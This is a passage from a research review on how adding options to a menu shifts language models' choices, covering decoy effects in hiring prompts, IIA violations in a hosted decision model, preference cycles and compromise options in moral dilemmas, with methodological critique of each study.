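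The instructions give a recruiter no reason to prefer either the target or the competitor, so the design aims for the near-tie that a decoy needs. But the years are also easy to add up, which gives the target and competitor 9 each and the decoy 7. As with the care plans, a decoy should have no effect on a model that adds up the years, so a shift toward the target suggests that the model isn't simply adding.

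### Six occupations and six orders

Valkanova and Yordanov tested each set of candidates in all six orders. For GPT-3.5, they used the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. They combined tokens that stood for the same candidate, such as "A" and "a", rescaled the totals to sum to 100%, and averaged the results over the six orders. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4, so they collected 100 answers for each order, or 600 per set of candidates.

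The table shows how the target's share of all choices changed when the decoy joined the menu.

| Occupation | Qualifications | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | years of clinical decision-making and of patient care | rose | rose |
| Full-stack developer | years of frontend and of backend work | rose | rose |
| Welder | years with each of two welding methods | rose | rose |
| House cleaner | years of cleaning homes and of cleaning for events | rose | rose |
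| Social psychologist | degree and years of counselling | rose | rose |
| Mechanical engineer | degree and years of computer-aided design | rose | no significant change |

For the last two jobs, the target had a PhD and three years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's degree and two years. On average, adding the decoy raised the target's share of choices more for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. These are absolute shares, so every real rise violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

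GPT-4's five increases were significant at the 1% level. With 600 answers per menu, a share near 50% has to change by about 7 percentage points to pass that test, so GPT-4's choices for the mechanical engineer may have shifted by a smaller amount. The five increases are also less general than the test makes them look, because the 600 answers come from only six prompts. Those answers give a precise measure of how GPT-4 responds to the six prompts, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to slightly different wording.

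The order of the candidates also had a large effect. In one order for the nurse job (decoy, competitor, target), GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy. Adding the decoy in this order also changes the target's letter from B to C, which may account for some of the increase. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) likewise found strong order effects in models' hiring and admissions choices, including a preference for the middle option.

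Averaging over all six orders removes most of this problem, because choosing by position alone would lower the target's average share when a third candidate joined. But when answers are this extreme, a reversal in one of the six orders changes the average by about 17 points. This may partly explain why GPT-4's shifts varied more between occupations than GPT-3.5's.

Some control shares were not close to 50%, although the two candidates were meant to tie. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that the order in which the prompt lists the two qualifications, which they did not control for, may matter. There was also no particular reason to expect a tie for the two jobs that require a degree, since a PhD with three years of experience need not be worth the same as a bachelor's degree with six. A target that starts with a high share has less room to gain, so differences between occupations may partly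 reflect these starting points.

Within each job, the target was always the same candidate. For the nursing job, it was the one with more patient care experience. If adding any third candidate made the models give patient care more weight, the result would look like a decoy effect. Ruling this out requires also testing a decoy that is inferior to the other candidate.

### A map of decoy positions

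Valkanova and Yordanov next gave the third candidate every combination of qualifications, from one to eight years of experience and from a certificate to a postdoc. Some of these candidates were better than the target or the competitor, so a recruiter could sensibly have hired them. The prompt therefore said that they lacked the work permit the job required. Psychologists call an attractive but unavailable option a phantom decoy.

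The table shows the general pattern across both models and all six jobs, with a nurse example for each position. Each example gives the years for clinical decision-making first, then patient care.

| Third candidate | How it compares | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 years | worse than the target on both | target gains |
| 5 and 2 years | worse than the competitor on both | competitor gains |
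| 2 and 2 years | worse than both original candidates | little change |
| 4 and 7 years, no permit | better than the target on both, but not than the competitor | target gains, less consistently |
| 1 and 8 years | makes the target the middle candidate | target gains, mainly with GPT-4 |
| 4 and 5 years | lies between the target and competitor | target loses |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence in the study. A decoy helped whichever candidate dominated it, so the models were responding to how the decoy compared with each of the other two candidates. They were not just giving more weight to the target's stronger qualification whenever there was a third candidate.

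Phantom decoys help to distinguish between explanations. On Simonson's account, people choose the target because its superiority to the decoy gives them a reason to. A phantom decoy beats the target, so it gives them a reason not to. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) makes a similar point about theories in which a dominated option provides information in favour of the option that beats it. The paper explains that these theories predict a phantom will reduce choices of the target, whereas in experiments people choose the target more often. The models show a weaker tendency in the same direction, which suggests that an argument from dominance is not the whole explanation for them either.

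When both qualifications were measured in years, the decoy had the strongest effect if it was worse than the target on both. When one qualification was a degree, the decoy had the strongest effect if it had the same degree as the target. This explains the exception for the mechanical engineer, where the original decoy had a master's degree. GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often once the decoy had a PhD like the target's.

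The prompt repeats the word "PhD", which could explain the engineer result. Repetition could not explain the results for the nurse or the welder, where the most effective decoys shared neither number with the target, so those results are better evidence that the models compare the candidates' qualifications.

GPT-4 chose the target more often when the extra candidate was extreme, such as a nurse with one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care, which suggests a compromise effect. A general preference for balanced candidates would not favour the target, because the target and competitor each have three more years of one kind of experience than of the other, but a preference for the middle candidate would. However, this is only a pattern on a map, and the experiment was not designed to test for a compromise effect.

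Valkanova and Yordanov also saw the target's share fall when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three, which they took as another sign of compromise. This is weaker evidence because a well-qualified third candidate would take choices from the target anyway, especially when the prompt calls for extensive expertise in both areas. A model that hires the nurse with four and five years of experience has chosen a compromise alternative, but that choice doesn't show how it ranks the other two.

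### Decoys of the same gender

The earlier prompts used "their" for every candidate. Valkanova and Yordanov then changed the pronouns so that either the target was a man and the competitor a woman, or the reverse, and the decoy was either a man or a woman. They kept the qualifications from the first experiment.

With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. The paper also reports that male targets almost always gained, whatever the decoy's gender, so its statement elsewhere that only decoys of the same gender worked is probably too strong. For two occupations, adding a male decoy made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose a female target, even though she was better qualified than the decoy in both respects.

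With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. It made no difference for three of the six jobs. For the other three, the decoy worked better when it had the same gender as the target and most people in the occupation. Six jobs are too few to tell whether this pattern is real.

The GPT-3.5 result suggests that an irrelevant similarity can strengthen a decoy, perhaps because it makes the target and decoy easier to compare. The result also means that a decoy effect can look like gender discrimination. If one gender is more common among the applicants, its members may more often appear beside a weaker applicant of the same gender, and so be chosen more often.

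GPT-3.5's results may not hold for newer models, which may treat gender differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias with pairs of CVs and found that the direction of the bias had changed over time. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a preference for applicants with names common among Black Americans. Models that favoured these names also tended to favour women's names. The study did not use decoys.

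### Warnings and different recruiters

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried to prevent the effect by adding a long warning to the prompt. In the warning, they explained decoys and phantom decoys and gave an example of a company hiring an interpreter. They then advised the model to compare candidates in pairs, ignore anyone who was worse than another candidate in every respect, and take its time.

On average, the warning did not significantly change the effect in either model. In GPT-4, it reduced and even reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but the effect became slightly stronger for other jobs. The reversal does not count as a success, because the decoy still changes the choice.

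These results don't show that warnings are useless. With only six occupations and a 1% threshold, the average change counted as significant only if it exceeded 1.6 times the standard deviation of the changes across occupations. The model also had to answer with one letter, so it could not write out the comparisons that the warning recommended. Hao and Lewis similarly found that explaining dominance to people made no difference, although their participants could think before answering.

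Changing the recruiter's role description made no significant difference either. The four versions ranged from a single sentence calling the model an expert recruiter to a paragraph about its "keen eye for fairness and precision". Three of them included an instruction to judge candidates only on their skills and experience. A model that switches from the competitor to the target does not clearly break this instruction, because the target's skills can still justify the choice.

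He and Liu (2025) later tested a much shorter warning in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*. They added one sentence telling four models to be mindful of cognitive bias. This could reduce a bias or increase it, depending on the model and the personality that the prompt had assigned to it.

### Medical articles beside an obvious falsehood

The same two researchers had earlier compared models with people, using articles about treatments for COVID-19. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked nine models to rate the credibility of three articles at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. One article was correct. Another, the target, contained misinformation made more convincing by details such as the number of participants in a trial. The third, which they called the decoy, was an "obviously false" article on the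 same subtopic as the target. In the control condition, a random article replaced the decoy.

This decoy is not asymmetrically dominated, because the models had to rate credibility alone, and an obvious falsehood is less credible than both the target and the correct article. The decoy could beat the correct article only if sharing the target's subtopic counted as an advantage, but the prompt told the models to disregard relevance. The models also did not always rate the decoy below the target. When GPT-4o judged articles on hydroxychloroquine, it gave the decoy an average rating of 3.57 and the target 3.27.

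The control condition causes another problem because it replaces the decoy with a random article, often a credible one, instead of removing it. A target might therefore get a lower rating there because it looks bad beside a good article, even if the decoy doesn't help it. Liu and He also looked for an effect only in the target's own rating, but a decoy effect requires the target to gain on a competitor. Their experiment is better understood as a test of contrast, meaning whether an article seems more credible beside a worse one.

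For three medical questions, the table counts the comparisons in which the target's rating changed significantly. It omits Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku because some of their printed averages duplicate another model's and conflict with the reported test results.

| Raters | Comparisons | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, four sets of articles in one conversation | 21 | 12 | 3 |
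| Seven models, each set in a new conversation | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| People, four sets in one session | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When GPT-4o saw the four sets in one conversation, its ratings of the target rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for all three questions. In new conversations, the models' ratings fell about as often as they rose. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the model has already read and the ratings it gave. Value tests usually put each dilemma in a new conversation, and this experiment gives little sign of a general effect in that setting.

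Liu and He conclude that models are more vulnerable than people. The comparison is unfair because the models received the full text of every article, while many of the 540 participants never opened the decoy. Human ratings also varied more, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect. Among people who opened all three articles, the target's rating rose by 0.41 points on the monoclonal antibody question, slightly more than the 0.33-point rise in GPT-4o's ratings. These people's ratings of the target did not rise on the other two questions.

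### What newer models have shown

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on the models in use in 2026. The hiring study used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 or earlier, and even its two models differed considerably.

The closest study to a repetition is He and Liu (2025), which combined hiring with choices of phones, holidays and careers. Adding a decoy changed the target's share by +4 percentage points for GPT-4o, +13 for Llama 3 70B, +10 for Llama 3 8B and −39 for GPT-4o-mini. But the published template for the phone questions labels the third phone "Decoy". It also prices that phone at $600, $850 or $1,000 and the target at $800 or $900, so the supposed decoy is cheaper in half of the possible combinations. A cheaper phone is not dominated, and a model that chooses it may be choosing sensibly. Such choices could partly explain the large drop for GPT-4o-mini.

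*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides better evidence on recent models. It tested 12 models that were publicly available in June 2026. Each model chose between two investments that differed in expected return and risk. The study then added a third that had a lower return and a higher risk than either. The models almost always preferred dominating investments to dominated ones, yet the third investment could still change the odds between the original two. Of six conditions, the two that the models satisfied least well were IIA and the condition that an investment's position on the menu should not matter.

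The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, and only the strength of their preferences changed. Buchanan and Foster measured this strength in log odds, where an increase of 1 raises a share from 50% to 73% but from 95% only to 98%. The same shift in log odds can therefore reverse a near-tie but barely change the share for a strongly preferred option. The study shows that adding a third investment affected some recent models' preferences even though both original investments dominated it. Because both dominated it, the study cannot show whether a decoy would help its target.

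The nurse experiment would be easy to repeat because Valkanova and Yordanov published their code. A repetition should let the model reason before it answers in one condition and require it to answer immediately with a letter in another. The first condition would be a fairer test of the advice to compare candidates in pairs, because the model could follow that advice while reasoning.

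## A pre-registered test of a model that returns option probabilities

The hiring study had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities by counting hundreds of answers. A commercial model called Jev writes no text and directly returns a probability for every option on the menu. Software can use it to decide, for example, which department should handle a message. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), the company TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026 and has not published its architecture, but states that it is not a large language model. Results from Jev are therefore only indirect evidence about chatbots.

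In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested whether Jev's probabilities satisfy IIA. They pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, questions and analysis before taking any measurements. They sent Jev 299,463 requests, which cost about $7.

### Bank queries and one extra label

Most of the questions came from two collections of short requests, one with 77 kinds of bank query and the other with 150 kinds of everyday request. In an invented example, a customer writes that a card ordered last week still hasn't come. The correct label is "card arrival", and the most tempting wrong one is "card delivery estimate". To find each query's strongest rival, Rajput and colleagues first offered Jev the full list of labels and noted which wrong label got the highest average probability. They then compared a menu of just the correct label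 and the rival with menus that also had one of five added options:

- an unrelated topic, such as "sports"
- a random label from the same collection, such as "exchange rate"
- the label most similar to the correct one
- the label most similar to the rival
- a paraphrase of the rival, such as "expected delivery date of card"

The researchers call all of these decoys, but they did not design any of them to be asymmetrically dominated.

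They measured the log odds in nats, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the rival's. Under IIA, adding an option to the menu leaves the log odds unchanged. To cancel any preference for the first option, they averaged over menus that listed the correct label before the rival and menus that listed it after. They analysed shifts only for queries where both labels had a probability of at least 5%, about a quarter of all queries.

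### Separating a shift from noise

For 39.5% of queries, Jev gave slightly different probabilities across three identical requests. The log odds would therefore change a little even if the added option had no effect. Averaging the sizes of these changes would not remove the error, because chance increases and decreases do not cancel when only their sizes are counted.

The researchers dealt with this by running every menu twice. Let d be the measured shift after adding an option, r₃ the difference between two runs of the same three-option menu, and r₂ the difference between two runs of the two-option menu. For each query, they computed:

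d² − (r₃² + r₂²) / 2

On average, d² equals the square of the true shift plus the noise variance from both menus. Each repeat difference contains the noise of two runs, so half its square gives, on average, the noise variance of one run. Subtracting this half for each menu from d² leaves, on average, the square of the true shift. Averaging over queries and taking the square root gives the typical size of the shift, regardless of direction. If the true shift is 0.20 nats and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the uncorrected figure would be 0.25. With no true shift, it would be 0.15 instead of zero. The correction assumes that the noise in one request is independent of the noise in the next.

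The table gives the results. The second column covers only bank queries, and the last column covers menus that listed the added option last.

| Added option | Its share of the probability | Size of shift, bank / everyday (nats) | Average shift toward correct label (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.1% | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label | 0.1% | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to correct label | 1.0% | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 |
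| Similar to rival | 1.3% | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of rival | 10.4% | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 |

All ten shifts in the third column were statistically significant, so Jev violates IIA. A shift of 0.20 nats turns an even split between the two labels into 55% to 45%, and a shift of 0.52 turns it into 63% to 37%. If the correct label starts at 70%, a shift of 0.20 moves it to 66% or 74%, depending on its direction, and a shift of 0.52 moves it to 58% or 80%. Shifts of this size leave most decisions unchanged. Across all bank queries, adding an option other than the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 5–6% of the time, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the request.

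The unrelated topic typically moved the odds by 0.20 nats or more, but its average effect was almost zero, so it must have pushed some queries toward the correct label and others toward the rival. A test that averages over many value dilemmas could miss such shifts, and a conclusion based on one dilemma could depend on them.

TypeSafe does not promise that Jev satisfies IIA. Li, He and Li (2026) report in *Beyond Calibration* that the company describes multiple-choice answers as relative to the options and yes/no answers as absolute. When they tested Jev with three labels, its probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between the two kinds of question.

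### A similarity effect for the rival

Adding a label similar to the rival moved Jev's odds toward the correct label by 0.10 nats (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12). The added label took probability mainly from the rival it resembled, which is a similarity effect. If Jev showed a decoy effect whenever two options were alike, the rival would have gained instead. The shift is small, enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5%. It grew to 0.18 nats when the added label came first on the menu.

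A label similar to the correct one should have taken probability from it. Such a label produced no detectable shift when listed last, and when listed first it moved the odds 0.10 nats toward the correct label, twice as much as a random label did. The evidence for a similarity effect therefore comes only from labels that resembled the rival.

Repeated words do not explain the shifts. In a check on 200 queries, the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description, and the shifts were at least as large.

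These results do not refute the decoy effects that Valkanova and Yordanov found in hiring, because the added labels were similar to the rival rather than dominated by it. A weaker nurse has fewer years of experience than the target, but labels for a bank query have no such attributes to compare. The labels probably don't meet the behavioural definition of asymmetric dominance either, because the competitor here is the correct answer and should usually beat the added label in a direct comparison. Rajput and colleagues say they have not yet tested dominance, compromise or regularity.

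### The paraphrase test

The paraphrase helps distinguish two theories of how an added option takes its share. Suppose half of commuters choose a car and half choose a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under Luce's rule, all three options have the same value, so each gets a third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third because of a difference in paint. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's rule in 1960.

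Amos Tversky proposed a different theory, elimination by aspects, in 1972. The chooser picks one aspect, such as privacy or a low fare, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option is left. The two buses share every aspect that matters, so they are kept or discarded together. The car is still chosen half the time, and the buses split the other half.

A paraphrase of the rival duplicates an existing option, like the blue bus in the red bus/blue bus problem. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the predictions, which assume that the paraphrase is as good a label as the original.

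| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | |
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev's answer | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label's share relative to the rival rose from 66% to 73% when the paraphrase was added. This violates Luce's rule even if the paraphrase is a worse label, because adding an option should not change the odds between the other two. Elimination by aspects comes closer, since the correct label lost only about 2 points, but that loss was statistically significant. The paraphrase got only a third of the probability that went to the two versions of the rival, although it scored higher than the original in a quarter of queries. The researchers call the result intermediate. The uneven split is weaker evidence against elimination by aspects than the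 lost points are, because a clumsy paraphrase may lack an aspect that the original has.

The same thing could happen in a value test that lists one value twice. If a menu of care plans described the daily nurse in two ways, the two descriptions might split the choices for health, and autonomy could come first even if the model's preference for it hadn't changed. Adding the paraphrase to the menu changed Jev's top choice for 15% of bank queries.

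### Longer lists and other models

The shifts grew with the number of options. When the researchers padded menus with unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255, the most that Jev accepts. A shift of 1.02 nats can move a probability of 70% down to 46% or up to 87%. The longest lists also shifted probability towards the rival on average, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. Padding with labels from the same collection caused a smaller typical shift, 0.80 nats at 255 options. Value tests usually have short menus, so the figure for four options is the most relevant to them.

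By contrast, putting up to 128 unrelated questions in the same request had practically no effect. The dependence is therefore limited to options within a single question. This is consistent with a model that reads those options together and scores each in light of the others, but nobody outside TypeSafe can inspect Jev to check.

The researchers ran the same comparison on two small models on their own computer. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then scales the scores to add up to 100%, so it should satisfy IIA almost by construction. Its odds typically moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, which confirms that the method does not produce large shifts where there are none. However, Jev was 8.7 points less accurate when it scored options separately by answering a yes/no question about each one.

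The other model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model without instruction tuning, and its prompt contains the whole list. One added option typically moved its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than Jev's. But it chose the correct label over the rival only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for Jev on the same queries. Its large shifts may partly reflect its limited ability at the task, so they are weak evidence of how stable a capable chatbot would be.

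In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model with an interface like Jev's. They kept the correct label and one rival fixed while adding other labels one at a time. IIA failed in both versions of Laya, and the odds moved toward the correct label on all three sets of questions. In the version they had trained further, each doubling of the list shifted the log odds by 0.16 to 0.41 nats on the scale of the reported probabilities. They did not control how similar the added labels were, so the result is evidence that IIA fails but not evidence of the similarity effect. The test of Jev itself covers only version 1.13.0, and *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) already used version 1.14.0.

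All these tasks have correct answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example closer to values, using an international survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, a shift of almost 0.9 nats, even though the removed answer had very little probability. The example is not a clean test of IIA, because removing the lowest answer makes "not very important" the bottom of the scale, which may change its meaning.

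### An index for twelve language models

The investment experiment by Buchanan and Foster, described above, provides numbers for ordinary language models making a real tradeoff. They turned D, the change in log odds after adding the dominated third investment, into an index:

I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

A score of 1 means that the odds did not change, and larger changes bring the score closer to 0. A change that gives a score of I would turn an even split into a share of 1 − I/2 for the favoured option. The table converts the scores of five of the 12 models into shares this way. These shares are approximate because each score is an average over many menus.

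| Model | IIA index | An even split would become |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 54% to 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 60% to 40% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.50 | 75% to 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 85% to 15% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 94% to 6% |

These shifts look much larger than Jev's, but two features of the index exaggerate some of them. First, the index does not correct for noise. Buchanan and Foster could read exact probabilities for Gemini and the open models, but they had to estimate those of Claude and GPT from 50 answers per three-option menu. If the true split were even on two menus with 50 answers each, chance alone would lower the score to about 0.84.

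The index also gives lower scores to models that express their preferences strongly. If a model's log odds are all ten times another's, the same relative disturbance produces a change ten times as large. Gemma 4 responded most strongly to differences in value and scored lowest, while Llama 3.1 (8B) responded least and scored highest. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama toward the same attitude to risk but with preferences of strength 1, 2 and 4, and the copies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. A model can therefore score low without often reversing its choice.

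How much a model violates IIA can also change with the prompt and with training. Gemma 4's score improved from 0.12 to 0.28 when the prompt presented the investments in a compact table. When the researchers rewarded a copy of Llama for several kinds of consistency, including keeping the odds the same with and without the dominated investment, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.36 for a copy trained only to match the desired attitude to risk.

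### More than one ranking

Even without a third option, a model's choices may not fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items. In one task, the models chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using characters from the Moral Machine, a collection of such dilemmas. The other tasks were about jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms.

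GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Researchers usually treat such cycles as noise around one ranking. This explanation can be tested. If every item has a fixed score, and each choice adds independent random noise of the same kind to the scores, then a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

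Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this condition and compared that with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. The violations were larger than in the simulations for nearly every model and task. They remained significant within each prompt wording and each order of the two items, so neither explains them. But the test rules out only independent noise, and a model that compares some pairs by age and others by social status could also produce cycles.

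The researchers propose that a language model switches between several internally consistent rankings. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ranking, and the gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the Moral Machine took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, compared with 2.6 for human answers.

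Several rankings do not always mean several sets of values, because the same pattern appeared for facts. Some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of the 50 cities by population put Denver third, while its main ranking put it 41st. Multiple rankings also do not explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the Moral Machine, but its choices still violated the condition significantly.

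Switching between rankings can look like a menu effect, as can pooling answers from models with different rankings. But switching cannot explain Jev's response to an unrelated topic. If the rankings and how often the model uses each stay fixed, an option chosen 0.1% of the time can move an even split by only about 0.002 nats, a hundredth of the shift that Rajput and colleagues measured.

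## Moral dilemmas with two extra options given to fifteen models

Jev's tasks had correct answers, and the investments came with numbers for return and risk. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied extra options in dilemmas where values conflict and no answer is correct. They gave 15 language models 307 dilemmas, each in a two-option and a four-option version. They wrote the added options to be attractive, so the experiment does not test decoys.

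### Four answers to one dilemma

GPT-5 wrote 156 of the dilemmas from summaries of film plots, and in each of these a person needs advice. The other 151 were adapted from an existing collection and describe conflicts that an AI system might face. Each dilemma has two original options, A and B, and two added ones. The compromise alternative keeps at least one main aim of each original option and uses a definite rule to settle the trade-off. The reframed alternative changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, a new person or institution, or a different time frame.

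The heart patient's dilemma can illustrate the format. The table is an invented example, not an item from the dataset.

| Option | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Let him stay at home and manage his own pills. |
| B | Send a nurse every day to give him his doses. |
| Compromise | Let him manage his own pills, but send a nurse if he misses two doses in a week. |
| Reframed | Ask his cardiologist for a simpler prescription that he can follow without supervision. |

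Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The researchers screened both sets.

Each model answered five differently worded prompts with the options shuffled, and its most frequent answer counted as its choice. The human choice was the most frequent answer among five judges. The judges of the four-option versions came from a group of 25 people aged 19 to 34, and other people judged the two-option versions.

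### How often the added options won

Across the 307 dilemmas, people chose the compromise in 36%, the reframed alternative in 25% and one of the original options in 39%. The averages for the 15 models were almost the same, at 38%, 22% and 40%. Both people and models therefore chose an added option more often than an original one. An exception was advice about safety and security, where they rarely chose either added option.

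The prompt encouraged choosing the added options because its criteria were whether each option was ethical, whether it was feasible and whether it helped resolve the conflict. An option designed to soften the conflict has an advantage on the last criterion. When Choi and colleagues removed the criteria, all 12 models in this check chose the added options less often than with the original prompt. When the prompt included only the criterion about resolving the conflict, 11 of the 12 chose the added options more often than with the original prompt.

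Counting only the most frequent of five answers can also exaggerate the lead of a popular option. Suppose each judge independently has a 40% chance of choosing the compromise and a 20% chance of choosing each of the other three options. The compromise would win about 51% of five-person votes, counting a tie as half a win. The size of the exaggeration depends on how much the five answers vary, and five people's answers may vary more or less than one model's answers to five prompts. The shares are a fair guide to which options were popular, but not to how often individual judges chose them.

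### Options written by people and by GPT-5

The close match between people and models disappears when the results are split by who wrote the added options. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each judge chose an added option.

| Judge | Written by people: compromise | Reframed | Either | Written by GPT-5: compromise | Reframed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 26% | 60% | 38% | 24% | 62% |
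| GPT-5 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| Average of 15 models | 26% | 15% | 41% | 52% | 30% | 82% |

Models chose the added options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them, while people's choices hardly changed. Models chose these options more often than people did in the GPT-5 set and less often in the other set, and the two differences happened to cancel out in the total.

Choi and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive, not causal, because the two sets contain different dilemmas. A middle course might have made more sense in the dilemmas with options written by GPT-5. If so, people should also have chosen the added options more often in those dilemmas, but they did so by only about 2 points. With so few dilemmas, chance alone could move that figure by 11 points in either direction, which is still far less than the models' 41-point difference. The dilemmas could also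 differ in a way that affects models but not people.

GPT-5's gap of 45 points was barely larger than the gap of about 41 points for the other models, which included Llama and Mistral models from other companies. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 recognised and favoured its own writing. Any preference for GPT-5's writing must be shared by the other models, which might prefer a style common to language models or find GPT-5's options clearer. GPT-5 had also helped to write the two original options, so the human-written additions may have stood out from them.

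GPT-5's options may also have been better. In a separate test, people recruited online compared alternatives by different authors. Human-written compromises won 29% of their comparisons overall, and GPT-5's won 58%. For reframed alternatives, the figures were 24% and 68%. GPT-5's advantage was smaller on feasibility, and it disappeared on that measure for reframed alternatives (44% against 43%). This may be one reason why the judges of the dilemmas chose human-written and GPT-5 options about equally often. These judges were choosing what to do, while the online raters were also assessing how well an option balanced the two sides or changed the conflict.

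Choi and colleagues could run a better test with material they already have, because thirteen models, including GPT-5, wrote alternatives for the same 164 dilemmas that people had written for. If the judges saw identical versions of A and B with options added by different writers, differences between dilemmas would not affect the comparison. Rewriting the human options in GPT-5's style, without changing the proposed action, would then separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the action.

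Until someone runs such a test, the authorship gap is a reason to be cautious about any value test with more than two options. A model that seems to avoid compromising between honesty and kindness may be avoiding only the compromise that one author wrote.

### Values that gained and lost

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every option with the values it served, using one to three of 16 values. They then compared the labels on the options the models chose from the two-option and four-option menus. The table gives the change in each value's share of all labels, in percentage points.

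| Value | People, advice | GPT-5, advice | People, AI dilemmas | GPT-5, AI dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | +5.8 | +8.4 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Freedom | −0.8 | −7.1 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| Truthfulness | −3.5 | −3.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Justice | −3.7 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| Adaptability | +1.1 | +1.1 | +2.7 | +6.2 |

In the advice dilemmas, wisdom rose from about 3% to 11.5% of the labels on GPT-5's choices, and freedom fell from about 12% to under 5%. For the other six models in the paper's comparison, wisdom's share also rose, and freedom's share fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points. For the people, freedom's share fell by under 1 point.

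The rise in wisdom probably doesn't reflect much change in priorities. The labelling instructions define wisdom as sound judgment and careful consideration of consequences, and a rule such as "send a nurse if he misses two doses" fits that description better than either original plan. GPT-5's reframed alternatives rarely received the wisdom label, so the compromises probably account for most of the increase. A model that chooses them will appear to prioritize wisdom more, even if it is only picking a plan that serves both freedom and safety.

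The difference over freedom is more interesting because it appears in both kinds of dilemma. Compared with people's choices, GPT-5's shifted away from freedom by 6.3 points in the advice dilemmas and by 3.7 points in the AI dilemmas. But each percentage for the advice dilemmas is based on at most 468 labels, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The comparison for people also has a source of error that the one for models lacks, because different people judged the dilemmas with and without the extra options. If those who judged the two-option versions happened to care less about freedom, that would hide a real shift away from it among people.

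### Why a change in values need not be a menu effect

Adding options can change which values a model's choices serve without changing the odds between the original options. Suppose a model chooses A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. If it chooses one of two new options in half of all cases once they are added, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) predicts 30% for A and 20% for B, which keeps the odds at 3 to 2.

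| Option | Value it serves | Before | After, if IIA holds | After, if the odds reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | freedom | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| B | protection | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Added options | wisdom | | 50% | 50% |

In the fourth column, freedom loses 30 points, protection loses 20 and wisdom gains 50, but the model still prefers A to B exactly as much as before. Freedom loses more only because it started with more points. In the last column, there is also a menu effect, because the model now prefers B to A. A summary of the value shifts would show large changes in both columns.

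In GPT-5's choices, the values did not lose share in proportion to their starting shares. In the advice dilemmas, freedom lost about 60% of its share and truthfulness about 20%. This doesn't show that the odds moved, because the added options are also labeled with values. If many of the compromises involved telling the truth and few left someone free to decide, truthfulness would recover much of its lost share and freedom would not.

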